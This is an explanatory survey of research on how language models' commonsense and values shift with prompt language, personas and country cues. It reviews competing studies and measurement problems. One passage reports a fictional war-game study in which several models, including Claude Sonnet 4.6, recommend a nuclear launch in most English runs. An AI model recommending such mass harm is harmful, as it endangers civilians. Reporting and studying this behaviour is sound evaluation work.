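# Cultural variation in the commonsense and values of language and vision-language models

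## What cultural variation in a model's output means and how it is elicited

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to reply to a written prompt. ChatGPT and its rivals run on such models. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images as well as text and answers in text. The same model can answer the same question differently depending on the language of the question, what the user has revealed about where they live, or where a photograph comes from. Researchers have been measuring this variation since the early 2020s. They disagree about how large it is, what causes it, and whether a good model would show more or less of it.

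Take a photograph from which one can estimate a temperature, and the question "What is the temperature?" Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, put questions like this to several models after conversations that revealed more or less about the user. In the barest version no conversation came first. In another the user had mentioned buying a thermometer at Fnac.com, a French retailer, or had given a phone number in the form 01 23 45 67 89. In the most open version the user had said "I am from France". The apt answer for a French user is 40 °C, and for an American 104 °F. One could go further and ask in French, or pick a photograph with a French shop sign in it. (Miao and colleagues threw such photographs out, because they wanted the conversation to be the only clue.)

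For some questions, the fact stays the same and only the wording changes. For others, such as which side of the road people drive on, the fact itself depends on the country. Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, point out that someone who asks this in Swahili or Japanese probably lives where the answer is "left". A reply to the question of whether an organisation's rules should never be broken expresses a value. When a model describes a picture, its approach to the task may differ. Sabir, Azinovič and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models*, print two captions by OpenAI's GPT-4o for one photograph. The English caption starts with a parked motorcycle, and the Japanese one starts with the beach and the palm trees behind it.

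Distinguishing cultural commonsense from values is useful because a model could correctly state which side of the road Kenyans drive on and still answer every question about rules and authority as an American might.

### Commonsense, general and cultural

General commonsense is knowledge that nearly everyone shares and so hardly anyone writes down, such as that lemons are sour or that a biological mother is older than her child. Cultural commonsense also goes unstated, but only within one group. Shen and colleagues give the example of red wedding dresses, which are usual in China, India and Vietnam but not in Italy or France.

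Their definition is broad and includes values, beliefs and norms as well as knowledge. A narrower definition, everyday knowledge that members of one culture take for granted and others may not share, is easier to work with because researchers can score a model's accuracy. They can mark a model right or wrong on what brides in India usually wear, but not on how important obedience is in a child. For questions about values, they can only ask which population's answers the model's answer is close to. Some cases involve both knowledge and values. In Japan and Romania, for example, guests bring gifts, and many people think they ought to.

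### Kinds of cultural framing

A cultural framing is anything in the input that points to a culture. Prompt language is the only framing present in every experiment, since every prompt is in some language. The prompt-language effect is the change in output when only the language changes. A country label is an explicit statement of the user's country, such as "I am from India". Cultural prompting tells the model to answer as a member of a named culture. Researchers often treat these last two as one framing because both name a culture or country, but a country label only describes the user, while cultural prompting tells the model to impersonate someone. For example, an Indian user who mentions their country when seeking advice on a contract is not asking the model to answer as a typical Indian would.

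Implicit cues are details that could reveal the user's country to a reader, like the French shop and the phone number above. Image content gives a VLM the same kind of cue. For example, a street scene from Osaka points to Japan regardless of the question's wording.

An experiment that changes two of these framings at once cannot separate their effects. If a researcher compares an English prompt that says "you are American" with an Arabic prompt that says "you are Saudi" and the answers differ, the difference might come from the persona, the language or an interaction between them. Crossing the framings, so that each language is paired with each persona, makes it possible to separate these effects. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) does this with prompts in English and simplified Chinese, each combined with an American cultural prompt, a Chinese one or none.

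Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, found that the effect of describing a survey respondent as Saudi or American depended on the language used. They gave a 24-question values survey in English and Arabic to JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer option and writes no text. Changing the respondent's nationality moved the answers in the direction of the published difference between the two countries. Along that direction, the change covered 87% of the difference in English and only 62% in Arabic, though in both languages the full pattern of changes was off by about 60% of the difference's size. They then mixed the languages, putting an Arabic description before English questions and the reverse, and traced the smaller Arabic figure mainly to the language of the questions. On the item about never breaking an organisation's rules, the Saudi personas agreed more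 strongly than the American ones in English, but the two answered alike in Arabic.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) tested ten models on 63 survey questions in eleven languages. Each prompt had four versions: the local language alone, the local language with a request to answer as a human, the local language with a request to answer as, say, a Turkish person, and that last request in English. Naming the culture brought the answers closer to those of real respondents than switching the language did, and doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) found a similar pattern in text-to-image models. Mentioning China raised the images' score for power distance (roughly, acceptance of unequal power) by 0.31 in English prompts and 0.28 in Chinese ones, while switching from English to Chinese changed no score by more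 than 0.09 on average.

Even a well-controlled comparison of prompt languages can mislead, because translation may change the question. One item in the World Values Survey asks about "having casual sex". *LLMs and Cultural Values* translates the German version back into English as asking about intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version as asking about sex outside a formal marital relationship. A model that answers these versions differently may only be responding to their different meanings.

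### What researchers borrowed from the study of people

Most tests of models reuse instruments that psychologists and sociologists built for humans. Some of these measure social orientation, which is whether a person puts the individual's aims first (independent) or the group and its relationships first (interdependent). Questionnaires ask people whether they agree with statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group". Another task asks people to complete sentences that begin "I am". According to *Which Humans?*, by Atari, Xue and colleagues, people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies tend to list personal traits, while others more often list roles and kin.

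A second family concerns cognitive style. *Culture and systems of thought* (Nisbett et al., 2001) argues that Westerners lean towards an analytic style, attending to the object, its category and formal rules, while East Asians lean towards a holistic style, attending to the whole field and the relations within it. The triad task is a quick test of this difference. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", an analytic thinker pairs hair with beard because they belong to the same category, while a holistic thinker pairs hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair.

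The classic visual evidence comes from a 2001 study in which Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett showed American and Japanese students animated underwater scenes and asked them to report what they had seen. The Americans focused on the large, bright, fast-moving fish, while the Japanese gave 60% more information about the background, such as rocks, the colour of the water and small stationary objects. A later eye-tracking study, summarised in *The Cross‐Cultural Interplay of Visual Attention and Artistic Design in Comics*, found that North Americans looked at the focal objects sooner and for longer, and that Asian participants were more likely to fixate on the background.

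The framework has two limitations when applied to models. It rests mostly on comparisons between East Asia and North America, as *Culture and Attention* sets out, so it offers little guidance on Kenya or Brazil. Grammar may also account for part of the apparent cultural difference. *Japanese Versus Chinese Differences in Picture Description and Recall* (Tajima and Duffield, 2010) proposed that the structure of Japanese may itself predispose its speakers towards the background.

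The grammatical concern is more serious for models, because text is all there is to measure. Sabir and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's free-text answers, to label each caption holistic if it began with the background and analytic if it began with the object. The judge also labeled about 12% of captions that people had written in English as holistic, and about 28% of the same captions after machine translation into Japanese, even though the writers' attention to the pictures had not changed.

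Researchers usually measure a model's values against the World Values Survey (WVS), which since 1981 has asked people in many countries about topics including religion, family, trust and politics. Its samples represent adults living in private households. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022, and Atari and colleagues had 94,278 respondents from 65 nations after cleaning the data. The Inglehart-Welzel map summarizes such answers on two axes. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the axis from traditional to secular-rational values tracks how large a part religious doctrine plays in a society, and the axis from survival to self-expression values tracks how freely people plan their lives apart from obligations to kin. A model that answers the same questions can be placed on the map alongside the countries. This measure is not quite neutral, since the same account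 calls the drift of countries towards secular, self-expressive values an "emancipatory moral progression".

The Hofstede dimensions began with a survey of employees at a large international company. The current questionnaire has 24 questions on five-point scales and yields six scores: power distance, individualism, masculinity (which some now call motivation towards achievement), uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Saudi Arabia's published score is 55 points higher than that of the United States on power distance and 66 points lower on individualism.

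Each of these scores is a weighted sum of the average answers to four questions, plus a constant that the researcher chooses. The constants behind the published country scores are not public, so a model's score of 40 cannot be meaningfully compared with Japan's 54. The difference between two profiles is still meaningful if both were computed with the same constant C, because (A + C) − (B + C) = A − B. Asseri and Asseri built all their measures on such differences. They also cite the warning in the questionnaire's manual that scores are comparable only between samples that match on everything except nationality. A language model is not a sample of people, so it can hardly meet that condition.

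### A country in place of a culture

All these instruments sort people by country, and most studies of models use either country or language as a proxy for culture. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of work on improving language systems' cultural abilities, found that 72.8% of papers used language as the main proxy and 22.2% used country or region.

Language is an imprecise proxy for culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a medical question in Spanish, which might come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. They share most of a language but differ in clinical norms, beliefs about health and available resources. Grouping people by country would separate these three, but it has its own problems. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological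 Lens* (2025) argues that national labels hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences within a country, and notes that one benchmark puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single heading.

*Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) reviewed 57 papers and found that about 37% called their own stand-in for culture limited. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté concede that equating culture with country is a "gross simplification" but defend it as good enough for broad comparisons.

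The harm in using country as a proxy for culture depends on what is measured. States and standards bodies set the side of the road people drive on, the currency and the units of measurement, so a country label is nearly enough for these topics, though Miao and colleagues had to leave Britain out of their questions on distance and room size because the British mix metric and imperial units. Views on divorce or obedience vary a great deal among neighbours, so a national average may describe few people.

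### How a culture could get into a model

During pretraining, a model learns to predict a vast body of text. People who write in Japanese write mostly about Japanese life, with Japanese assumptions, so a prompt in Japanese may produce text with those assumptions. Developers then tune the model on sample instructions and on ratings of its answers, often by people, which pushes it towards what the raters prefer. Atari and colleagues ask whose text and whose feedback these are, and note that societies differ in what they count as harmful or offensive. Pretraining should make a model's answers vary with the language of the prompt, while a single round of tuning for everyone should make them more alike across languages. Observers outside the companies can seldom tell which stage produced a given pattern.

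In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag 5.6 million items from open training datasets for cultural content. The model marked about 65% of a pretraining sample as cultural, 12% of an instruction-tuning set, 18% of a preference-tuning set and under 1% of a set for training step-by-step reasoning, which is nearly all mathematics. The 65% probably overstates the share of cultural content on the web, because small languages make up far more of the sample than they do of the web. Human annotators also agreed only loosely on what counts as cultural. The drop after pretraining is still too large for these problems to explain.

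### Cohen's d

Studies of prompt language often report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) supplies convenient numbers. In one task on cognitive style, models produced 10.71 objects on average when prompted in Chinese (standard deviation 4.70) and 8.91 when prompted in English (2.26). With groups of equal size, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two squared deviations:

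√((4.70² + 2.26²) / 2) ≈ 3.69, so d = (10.71 − 8.91) / 3.69 ≈ 0.49.

By the usual rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the counts follow a bell curve, a d of 0.49 means that a random Chinese response has a higher count than a random English one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

This scale is sensible for people because its denominator is the spread among individuals. For a model, the denominator may be only the spread among repeated runs, which can be tiny. Asseri and Asseri found that JEV's answers to a repeated prompt had a standard deviation of about 0.03 on a five-point scale. A shift of 0.03 points, too small for any reader to notice, would then count as d = 1. Reports of a large d for a model should therefore include the raw difference.

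### The positions in dispute

One view is that a model's output reflects the culture associated with the prompt's language. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, report that GPT's responses are more interdependent and holistic in Chinese and more independent and analytic in English.

Others think that a model given no cultural framing tends to answer as a respondent from a Western country would, and that this Western default still shows in its answers whatever framing one adds. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested eight models, two of them Chinese, and found that most were closest to the United States when the prompt named no culture.

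Sceptics reply that much of what both camps measure is noise. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that trivial changes in the layout of a survey question often changed a model's answers by more than countries differ from one another. *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025) makes a similar criticism of Lu and colleagues' work.

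The remaining disagreement is about whether models should adapt their answers to the user's culture. Some want a model to do this, as a considerate local would. Others fear that it relies on stereotypes and leads to homogenization, where answers for different members of a group become more like the group's typical answer. On some questions, these critics want the model to give everyone the same answer.

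## The view that the language of a prompt brings a culture with it

If Chinese text carries Chinese assumptions, a model should answer more like a Chinese respondent when prompted in Chinese. Lu and colleagues tested this in a 2025 article in *Nature Human Behaviour* by giving models the questionnaires and puzzles that psychologists use to compare Americans with East Asians. They predicted that answers in Chinese would be more interdependent and holistic than answers in English.

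The researchers used an American model, OpenAI's gpt-4-1106-preview (a version of GPT-4), and a Chinese one, Baidu's ERNIE-3.5-8K-0205. Each model answered each measure 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. The researchers reset the model after every run so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes the procedure for the psychology news site PsyPost and interviews two of the researchers.

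### What Lu, Song and Zhang found

Four of the seven tasks concerned social orientation. In three of these, the model rated statements about groups, such as "Individuals should stick with the group even through difficulties". The fourth used pictures of two circles, ranging from completely separate to almost completely overlapping, and the model picked the one that best represented a person's relationship with family, friends, relatives or colleagues. When prompted in Chinese, both models agreed more with the collectivist statements and picked circles that overlapped more.

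The other three tasks concerned cognitive style. For the attribution task, the models read vignettes about people's behaviour and rated how much personality or circumstances had caused it. They gave more weight to circumstances when prompted in Chinese and to personality when prompted in English.

The syllogism task used valid arguments with absurd conclusions, such as that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants and all things made of plants are healthy. The conclusion follows logically, but the premise that all things made of plants are healthy is false. The models accepted such arguments more often in English than in Chinese, which fits the idea that holistic thinkers rely more on intuition than on formal rules.

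Finally, the models estimated how likely a situation was to change, such as whether two children who fight in kindergarten might become lovers as adults. Both models gave higher probabilities of change when prompted in Chinese, which fits the idea that holistic thinkers see the world as fluid.

Lu and colleagues also analysed the form of the answers. In Chinese, the models more often replied that the answer depended on the situation, or gave a range of scores instead of a single number.

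The agreement between tasks is the strongest part of this evidence. If a model were simply more likely to agree with any statement in Chinese, its collectivism score would rise, but that would not make it pick overlapping circles or reject the argument about cigarettes. A bad translation could also distort the results of one task, but bad translations would be very unlikely to push seven tasks in the predicted direction in two companies' models.

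The size of the effects is harder to judge. Two of the researchers, Lu Doris Zhang and Jackson Lu, told Dolan that they were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". But a large Cohen's d can come from a tiny spread between runs, and that may have happened here. According to Sun and Wang, Lu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 0. At that setting the model nearly always picks the likeliest word, so the 100 runs may be nearly identical.

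### Slogans and personas

Lu and colleagues also tested a task closer to ordinary use than filling in a collectivism scale. They asked GPT which advertising slogan a company should choose for products including insurance and toothbrushes. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* quotes the two insurance slogans, "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance." and "Your family's future, your promise. Our insurance." GPT tended to recommend the family slogan when asked in Chinese and the individual one when asked in English.

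A marketing manager who asked in only one language would never see this change in practical advice. The change may reflect the likely audience rather than a general tendency to favour the family. Someone who asks in Chinese for help with a slogan is probably selling to Chinese customers, and a human consultant would take that into account too. One could test this by asking in English about a campaign in Shanghai and in Chinese about a campaign in Chicago. If the advice depended on the city rather than the language, the audience would be the better explanation.

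Users can change the answers without changing the language of the prompt. In an exploratory analysis, Lu and colleagues added the sentence "You are an average person born and living in China" to English prompts. The answers became more interdependent and holistic, much like those to Chinese prompts. Since a single English sentence can produce the Chinese pattern, the pattern does not require a prompt in Chinese. This is what one would expect if language works as a cue to who is speaking, and it is evidence against the idea that the pattern depends on Chinese grammar.

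MIT Sloan, the business school where Lu works, therefore suggests that a US company entering the Chinese market could have the model take the role of an average person living in China before asking its questions. The researchers are more worried about users who don't think to do this. In the school's press release, *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), Zhang points to Singapore and Malaysia, where many people use English but the culture, she says, is collectivist. Most English training text comes from individualistic countries such as the United States, so these users may get American assumptions along with the language. If English brings a culture with it, that culture is the one shared by the people who wrote most of the text, and it may not be the user's own.

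Zhang and Lu told Dolan that they are not claiming a model has a culture as a person does. They think the tendencies probably reflect cultural patterns in the training text. They tested only two languages, and they warn against generalizing to other models or later versions.

### Sun and Wang's reply

The linguists Kun Sun and Rong Wang published their reply in October 2025. They accept that Lu and colleagues saw the patterns they reported, but deny that the patterns are stable or that culture is the most likely cause.

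Some of their criticism concerns the small number of test items in the study. By their count, the three collectivism questionnaires had 21 items in total, the attribution task had 12 vignettes, and the tasks on syllogisms and expected change had four items each. Running four syllogisms 100 times gives a precise average for those four, but it cannot show whether another 30 would give similar results.

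Sun and Wang also object that Lu and colleagues released neither their items nor their prompts. Many questions from published scales are probably in the training text, so a model might recall how Chinese and American respondents usually answer them. Lu and colleagues say they took steps to prevent this, but nobody can check without the materials. Sun and Wang say that only the attribution task used unpublished items.

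Another complaint is that a collectivism scale presupposes a respondent with a self-concept, which a language model lacks. This complaint is weaker against Lu and colleagues, who say that models have no culture of their own. Researchers can use a human scale just to describe text, but then they can't assume that a high score predicts anything else. The slogan experiment is a modest attempt to test whether it does.

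Sun and Wang's argument about causes is better supported. A difference between Chinese and English answers could come from cultural content in the training text, the structure of the languages, or the way a model splits each language into units. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) suggests that grammar may matter. Chinese writers usually put the cause before the effect, while English writers use both orders. Models processing matched sentences gave more weight to causes in Chinese and to effects in English, and they reasoned less accurately when a Chinese sentence departed from the usual order. Because attribution tasks are about causes, a pattern that comes from sentence structure could be mistaken for a cultural way of thinking.

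Sun and Wang sent their concerns to *Nature Human Behaviour* as a comment. They say the journal replied that the comment did not further clarify the original study or "fundamentally challenge or criticize its conclusions" to the extent it looks for. Sun and Wang then published the comment themselves. In the interview that Dolan published three months later, Zhang and Lu repeated their conclusions and did not mention the criticism.

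### The new experiments

Sun and Wang also ran their own experiments on eight newer models. Four were American (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5) and four were Chinese (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-30B, Kimi K2 and ERNIE 4.5). They set the temperature to 0 and used 30 to 60 items in each main experiment. Because they did not have the original materials, they wrote new items modelled on published ones.

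| Task | Lu and colleagues | Sun and Wang | Models whose answers differed by language in Sun and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social orientation | 21 statements about groups | 60 items on whether people and relationships change | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| Attribution | 12 vignettes | 30 vignettes | ERNIE, GPT, Qwen |
| Syllogisms | 4, valid but implausible | 30, consistent or inconsistent with collectivist values | None |
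| Expected change | 4 questions | 30 predictions about relationships | GPT, Kimi |
| Overlapping circles | Pictures for several relationships | 4 pictures | ERNIE (too few items for a test) |

Averaged over the eight models, language made almost no difference. In the experiment on change, the models gave ratings between 0 and 1, and the average ratings in the two languages differed by 0.005. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.002 to 0.013, which rules out a large average effect on these items. By comparison, adding a sentence about how people grow and adapt raised the ratings by 0.165.

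The results for single models are less consistent. Of the 32 comparisons (eight models in four main experiments), seven were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce one or two, so language evidently had some effect. However, scores were higher in Chinese in four of the seven and lower in three. GPT's ratings of expected change rose from 3.50 in English to 3.73 in Chinese, as Lu and colleagues would predict, while Kimi's fell from 3.93 to 3.63. The largest difference, Qwen's on attribution, was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale. These results are poor evidence that a culture comes with the language.

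### Problems with the reply

The experiments in Sun and Wang's reply differ significantly from the originals and, apart from the four circle pictures, hardly test social orientation. Sun and Wang present their items on change as a better replication of the three collectivism questionnaires, but their printed example describes two people in conflict and asks how likely their relationship is to improve. This is a question about change, similar to the one about the fighting children. A model could put the group before the individual in every answer and still have no particular opinion on whether these two people will reconcile.

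The attribution experiment has a more serious problem. According to their summary of the design, Sun and Wang told the models, in both languages, to respond as an "average Chinese person". Lu and colleagues had found that nearly the same instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones. If they are right, the instruction should have removed the difference that Sun and Wang were looking for. Sun and Wang also ran the prompts without a persona and report no significant difference between the two versions, which partly answers this objection. But the results they print come from the version with the persona, so it would help to see the attribution scores without it.

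The wording of the instructions may have flattened the answers too. The one template that the supplement prints forbids assumptions about unstated details and names cultural background, personality traits and environmental conditions as examples. If a scenario lacks detail, the model must give the neutral rating of 4. For an attribution task this is self-defeating, because the task measures which assumptions people make when a story leaves the cause open. (The template carries the title of the experiment on change, but its instructions ask for ratings of four statements and for the influence of personal and environmental factors, which fits the attribution task better.)

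The scoring raises a further doubt. Each vignette came with four statements, and the design contrasts internal traits with external pressures, but the results table gives only one difference per model. If that figure averages both kinds of statement, a shift from blaming character to blaming circumstances would cancel out and appear as no change.

In the syllogism experiment, the supplement mainly compares "knowledge-based" items with "reasoning-based" ones, which is unrelated to the original hypothesis. The models got about 40% of the knowledge-based items and 34% of the reasoning-based items right. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would get 50%, so something may be wrong with the items or the scoring. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini gave the same answer in both languages 87% to 93% of the time, which is decent evidence of consistency on these items, but the items were not the valid but absurd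 arguments that Lu and colleagues used.

Sun and Wang also required a written justification of 20 to 50 words, to encourage more deliberate answers. This requirement is unlikely to have wiped out an effect that appears in quick answers, because the printed output format puts the score before the reason. A model writes from left to right, so the written reason could not have shaped the score or made it more deliberate.

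Finally, the reply used later versions of GPT and ERNIE. Both articles could be correct if the old versions' answers varied with the language of the prompt and the new versions' answers do not. Developers may have removed the difference through training, intentionally or not.

### Newer tests

Later work shows that prompt language can still matter in newer models, though it does not settle the argument between the two teams. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, for instance, attribution shifted slightly in the predicted direction, but categorization did not.

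*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports the closest parallel to the slogan experiment. ChatGPT-4o read about a friend with symptoms of depression and rated how likely it was to recommend a therapist. Its average rating was 81.2 when the key message was in English and 72.3 when it was in Chinese. The difference is large, and advice about therapy could matter much more than a slogan.

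The same experiment also varied where the friend lived. ChatGPT rated the depression as slightly more severe when prompted in English than in Chinese (68.2 against 66.7), but as more severe for a friend in China than for one in the United States (68.6 against 66.3). The friend's country had no significant effect on the recommendation. If writing in Chinese had the same effect as mentioning China, one would expect both to shift the severity ratings in the same direction, so this result counts against the simple version of the view. The comparison is imperfect, because the country described the friend and the language might suggest something about the person asking.

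In other cases, models do not reproduce a difference between speakers of two languages. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) tested words like "this" and "that", whose meaning depends on where the speaker stands. In one condition, Chinese speakers split 52% to 44.5% between two readings, while English speakers split 81.5% to 18.5%. The models showed no such difference, and their answers in both languages were closer to the English speakers' pattern. A habit so closely tied to a language should be among the easiest for a prompt in that language to elicit.

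### The language a model reasons in

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning need not be in the language of the prompt.

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the effect of the language a moral dilemma is written in from the effect of the language the model reasons in. In one example, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it read the story in English and supported them when it read the Chinese translation. To find the source of such reversals, Li and colleagues paired each story language with each reasoning language, using 847 dilemmas from an English-language internet forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection.

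Let Y(s, r) be a summary of a model's verdicts, such as the share of people it finds at fault, when the story is in language s and the reasoning is in language r. The effect of the reasoning language is then

½ ( |Y(English, Chinese) − Y(English, English)| + |Y(Chinese, Chinese) − Y(Chinese, English)| ).

The effect of the story language is calculated the same way, with the roles of the two languages swapped. Across the nine models that completed all four conditions, changing the reasoning language moved the verdicts by 7.2 percentage points and changing the story language moved them by 3.5. Because the calculation uses absolute values, shifts in opposite directions cannot cancel, and even random fluctuation would give a figure above zero. The ratio of about two to one is therefore more informative than either figure alone, and it held when Li and colleagues redid the translations with Google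 Translate.

Li and colleagues controlled the reasoning with an instruction that reads, in one version, "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". This changes the language but also gives the model a persona, and Lu and colleagues had already shown that a Chinese persona can have a large effect. Li and colleagues were aware of this risk and ran a separate control for style, but a neutral instruction about which language to write in would still isolate the effect of language better.

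Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used such an instruction in a fictional conflict where the model advises a nation that has nuclear weapons against an opponent that has none. Nine rounds of escalation are scripted, and the model chooses only the final move. A nuclear launch guarantees victory and carries no risk of retaliation. The prompt mentions neither civilians nor morality.

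Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones when both sides were level before the last round. When a model's side was already certain to win, the rates were 40% in English and 0% in Japanese for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 53% and 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

Touchent then crossed the languages for Sonnet, in the situation where a launch was unnecessary:

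| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% | 37% |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The language of the reasoning again mattered more. In the top row, the two prompts differ only in the instruction about reasoning, so a faulty translation of the scenario cannot explain the fall from 93% to 37%.

Touchent suggests that Japanese text reflects the memory of the atomic bombings. Japanese has a prefix, *hibaku*, that marks people, pianos, trees and streetcars as exposed to the bomb, and Sonnet often mentioned the loss of millions of lives when reasoning in Japanese. The view depends on links like this between a specific history and a language. But no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and French also lowered Sonnet's launch rate to 0% when its side was already winning. Perhaps switching away from English lowers the rate, at least for Sonnet,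 and Japanese history contributes less than it seems to.

The wording of the instruction mattered about as much as the language did. Requiring Sonnet to write all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. Repeated runs still test only one story, so Sun and Wang's complaint about the number of items applies here as well.

### What a decisive replication would hold fixed

A first test would be to rerun the original items and prompts on the original model versions, if OpenAI and Baidu still offer them. Running the same items on current models would show whether the models had changed, and running new items on the old models would show whether the result depended on the particular questions. Sun and Wang changed the items, instructions and models together, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

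The new items should measure the same things as the old ones, so the collectivism items should be about groups, and the syllogisms should be valid with implausible conclusions. Bilingual speakers could write half of the items in Chinese and half in English, then translate each half into the other language, so that neither language is always the translated one. Several paraphrases of each item would indicate roughly how much wording affects a model's answers within one language. If the answers to two English versions differ as much as the answers to an English and a Chinese version, culture would explain little of the difference between the languages.

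The main comparison should use no persona. Other conditions could add a Chinese or an American persona in both languages, since an English prompt with a Chinese persona is only one of the combinations that matter. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) similarly keeps the sentence that names the user's country and changes only the language around it. For models that reason before answering, the experimenter also has to keep the language of the reasoning fixed, or vary it independently of the prompt language, as Li and colleagues did.

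The way researchers count their data matters as much as the study's design. Running one syllogism a hundred times is not the same as testing a hundred syllogisms, so the analysis has to allow for differences between items as well as between runs. Researchers should also say beforehand how large a raw shift must be to count. Otherwise one team can call a shift of a few hundredths of a point a large effect, while another can call a shift of half a point in a single model negligible because the average over eight models is zero.

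Researchers should ask bilingual people to answer the same items in both languages. Their answers may also shift, and not only because of culture. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which people made more utilitarian moral choices in a foreign language. Without that comparison, researchers could find a reliable difference between a model's English and Chinese answers and still not know whether it resembles anything Chinese and English speakers do.

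## The view that a Western default persists under every framing

A model that answers more like a Chinese person when prompted in Chinese may still answer very differently from people in China. Lu and colleagues compared a model's English answers with its Chinese ones, which shows that the answers change but not how close either set is to the answers of real populations. Researchers who compare models with survey respondents often find that the models' answers start near those of a Western country and stay closer to them than they should. On this view, prompting in Hindi or adding the sentence "I am from India" does change a model's answers, but seldom enough. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, make the related point that a model can communicate well in a language without representing the culture of its speakers.

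The view is that models give Western answers by default and that some of this Western lean remains however the prompt is framed. A model that answered like a Finn by default and exactly like a Jordanian on request would confirm the first claim and refute the second.

### The starting point

Much of this work builds on *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024), which placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the Inglehart-Welzel map.

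The map rests on ten survey measures, including happiness, trust in other people, the importance of God, national pride and whether abortion is ever justifiable. Tao and colleagues took the answers of 393,536 people from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They standardised each answer and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the ten answers along which people differ most. The two largest components, PC1 and PC2, give each person a position:

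x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 (survival to self-expression)

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01 (traditional to secular)

A country's position is the average of its people's positions, and 107 countries and territories had enough data. The two components account for 39% of the variation in the answers, so countries that are close together on the map can still have different answers to many questions.

The models answered the same ten questions in English, as "an average human being" or in one of nine similar roles, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". Tao and colleagues applied the human weights to these answers and measured the straight-line distance from each model to each country. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana. All five models leaned towards self-expression. They varied more on the secular axis, with no trend from older to newer models.

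"Western" describes this result better than "American", because the closest neighbours the study lists are countries such as Finland, Sweden, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and never the United States. The result is also odd, because the prompt asked for an average human being. Most people live in countries that are far from Finland on this map, so an accurate answer should not have been close to Finland.

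Tao and colleagues used only English prompts. They list this as one possible cause of the lean toward Western values, along with the training text and the values of a US-based development team.

Later work finds a similar lean in other companies' models. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the procedure with twelve models, including four from China and one Arabic model with Saudi and Chinese developers. Two models, including the Arabic one, refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten fell in its self-expressive half, although their individual positions were noisy.

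Finding a model in that half is a weaker result than finding it near a Western country. Two small Chinese models scored too high on the secular axis to fit on the published chart. GPT-4o-mini scored 6.05 for self-expression, compared with 3.66 for GPT-4o. A model can land where no country would because its position comes from a few answers that may all be extreme, while a country's position averages the answers of thousands of people who disagree.

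### What naming a country changes

Tao and colleagues then tried cultural prompting. They told the models to answer as an average human being "born in" a country and "living in" it, and did this for all 107. GPT-4o's distances changed as follows:

| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all countries | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
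| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |

The average distance fell by about a third. The distance shrank for 71% of the countries with GPT-4o and for 81% with GPT-4-turbo. The two oldest models improved less.

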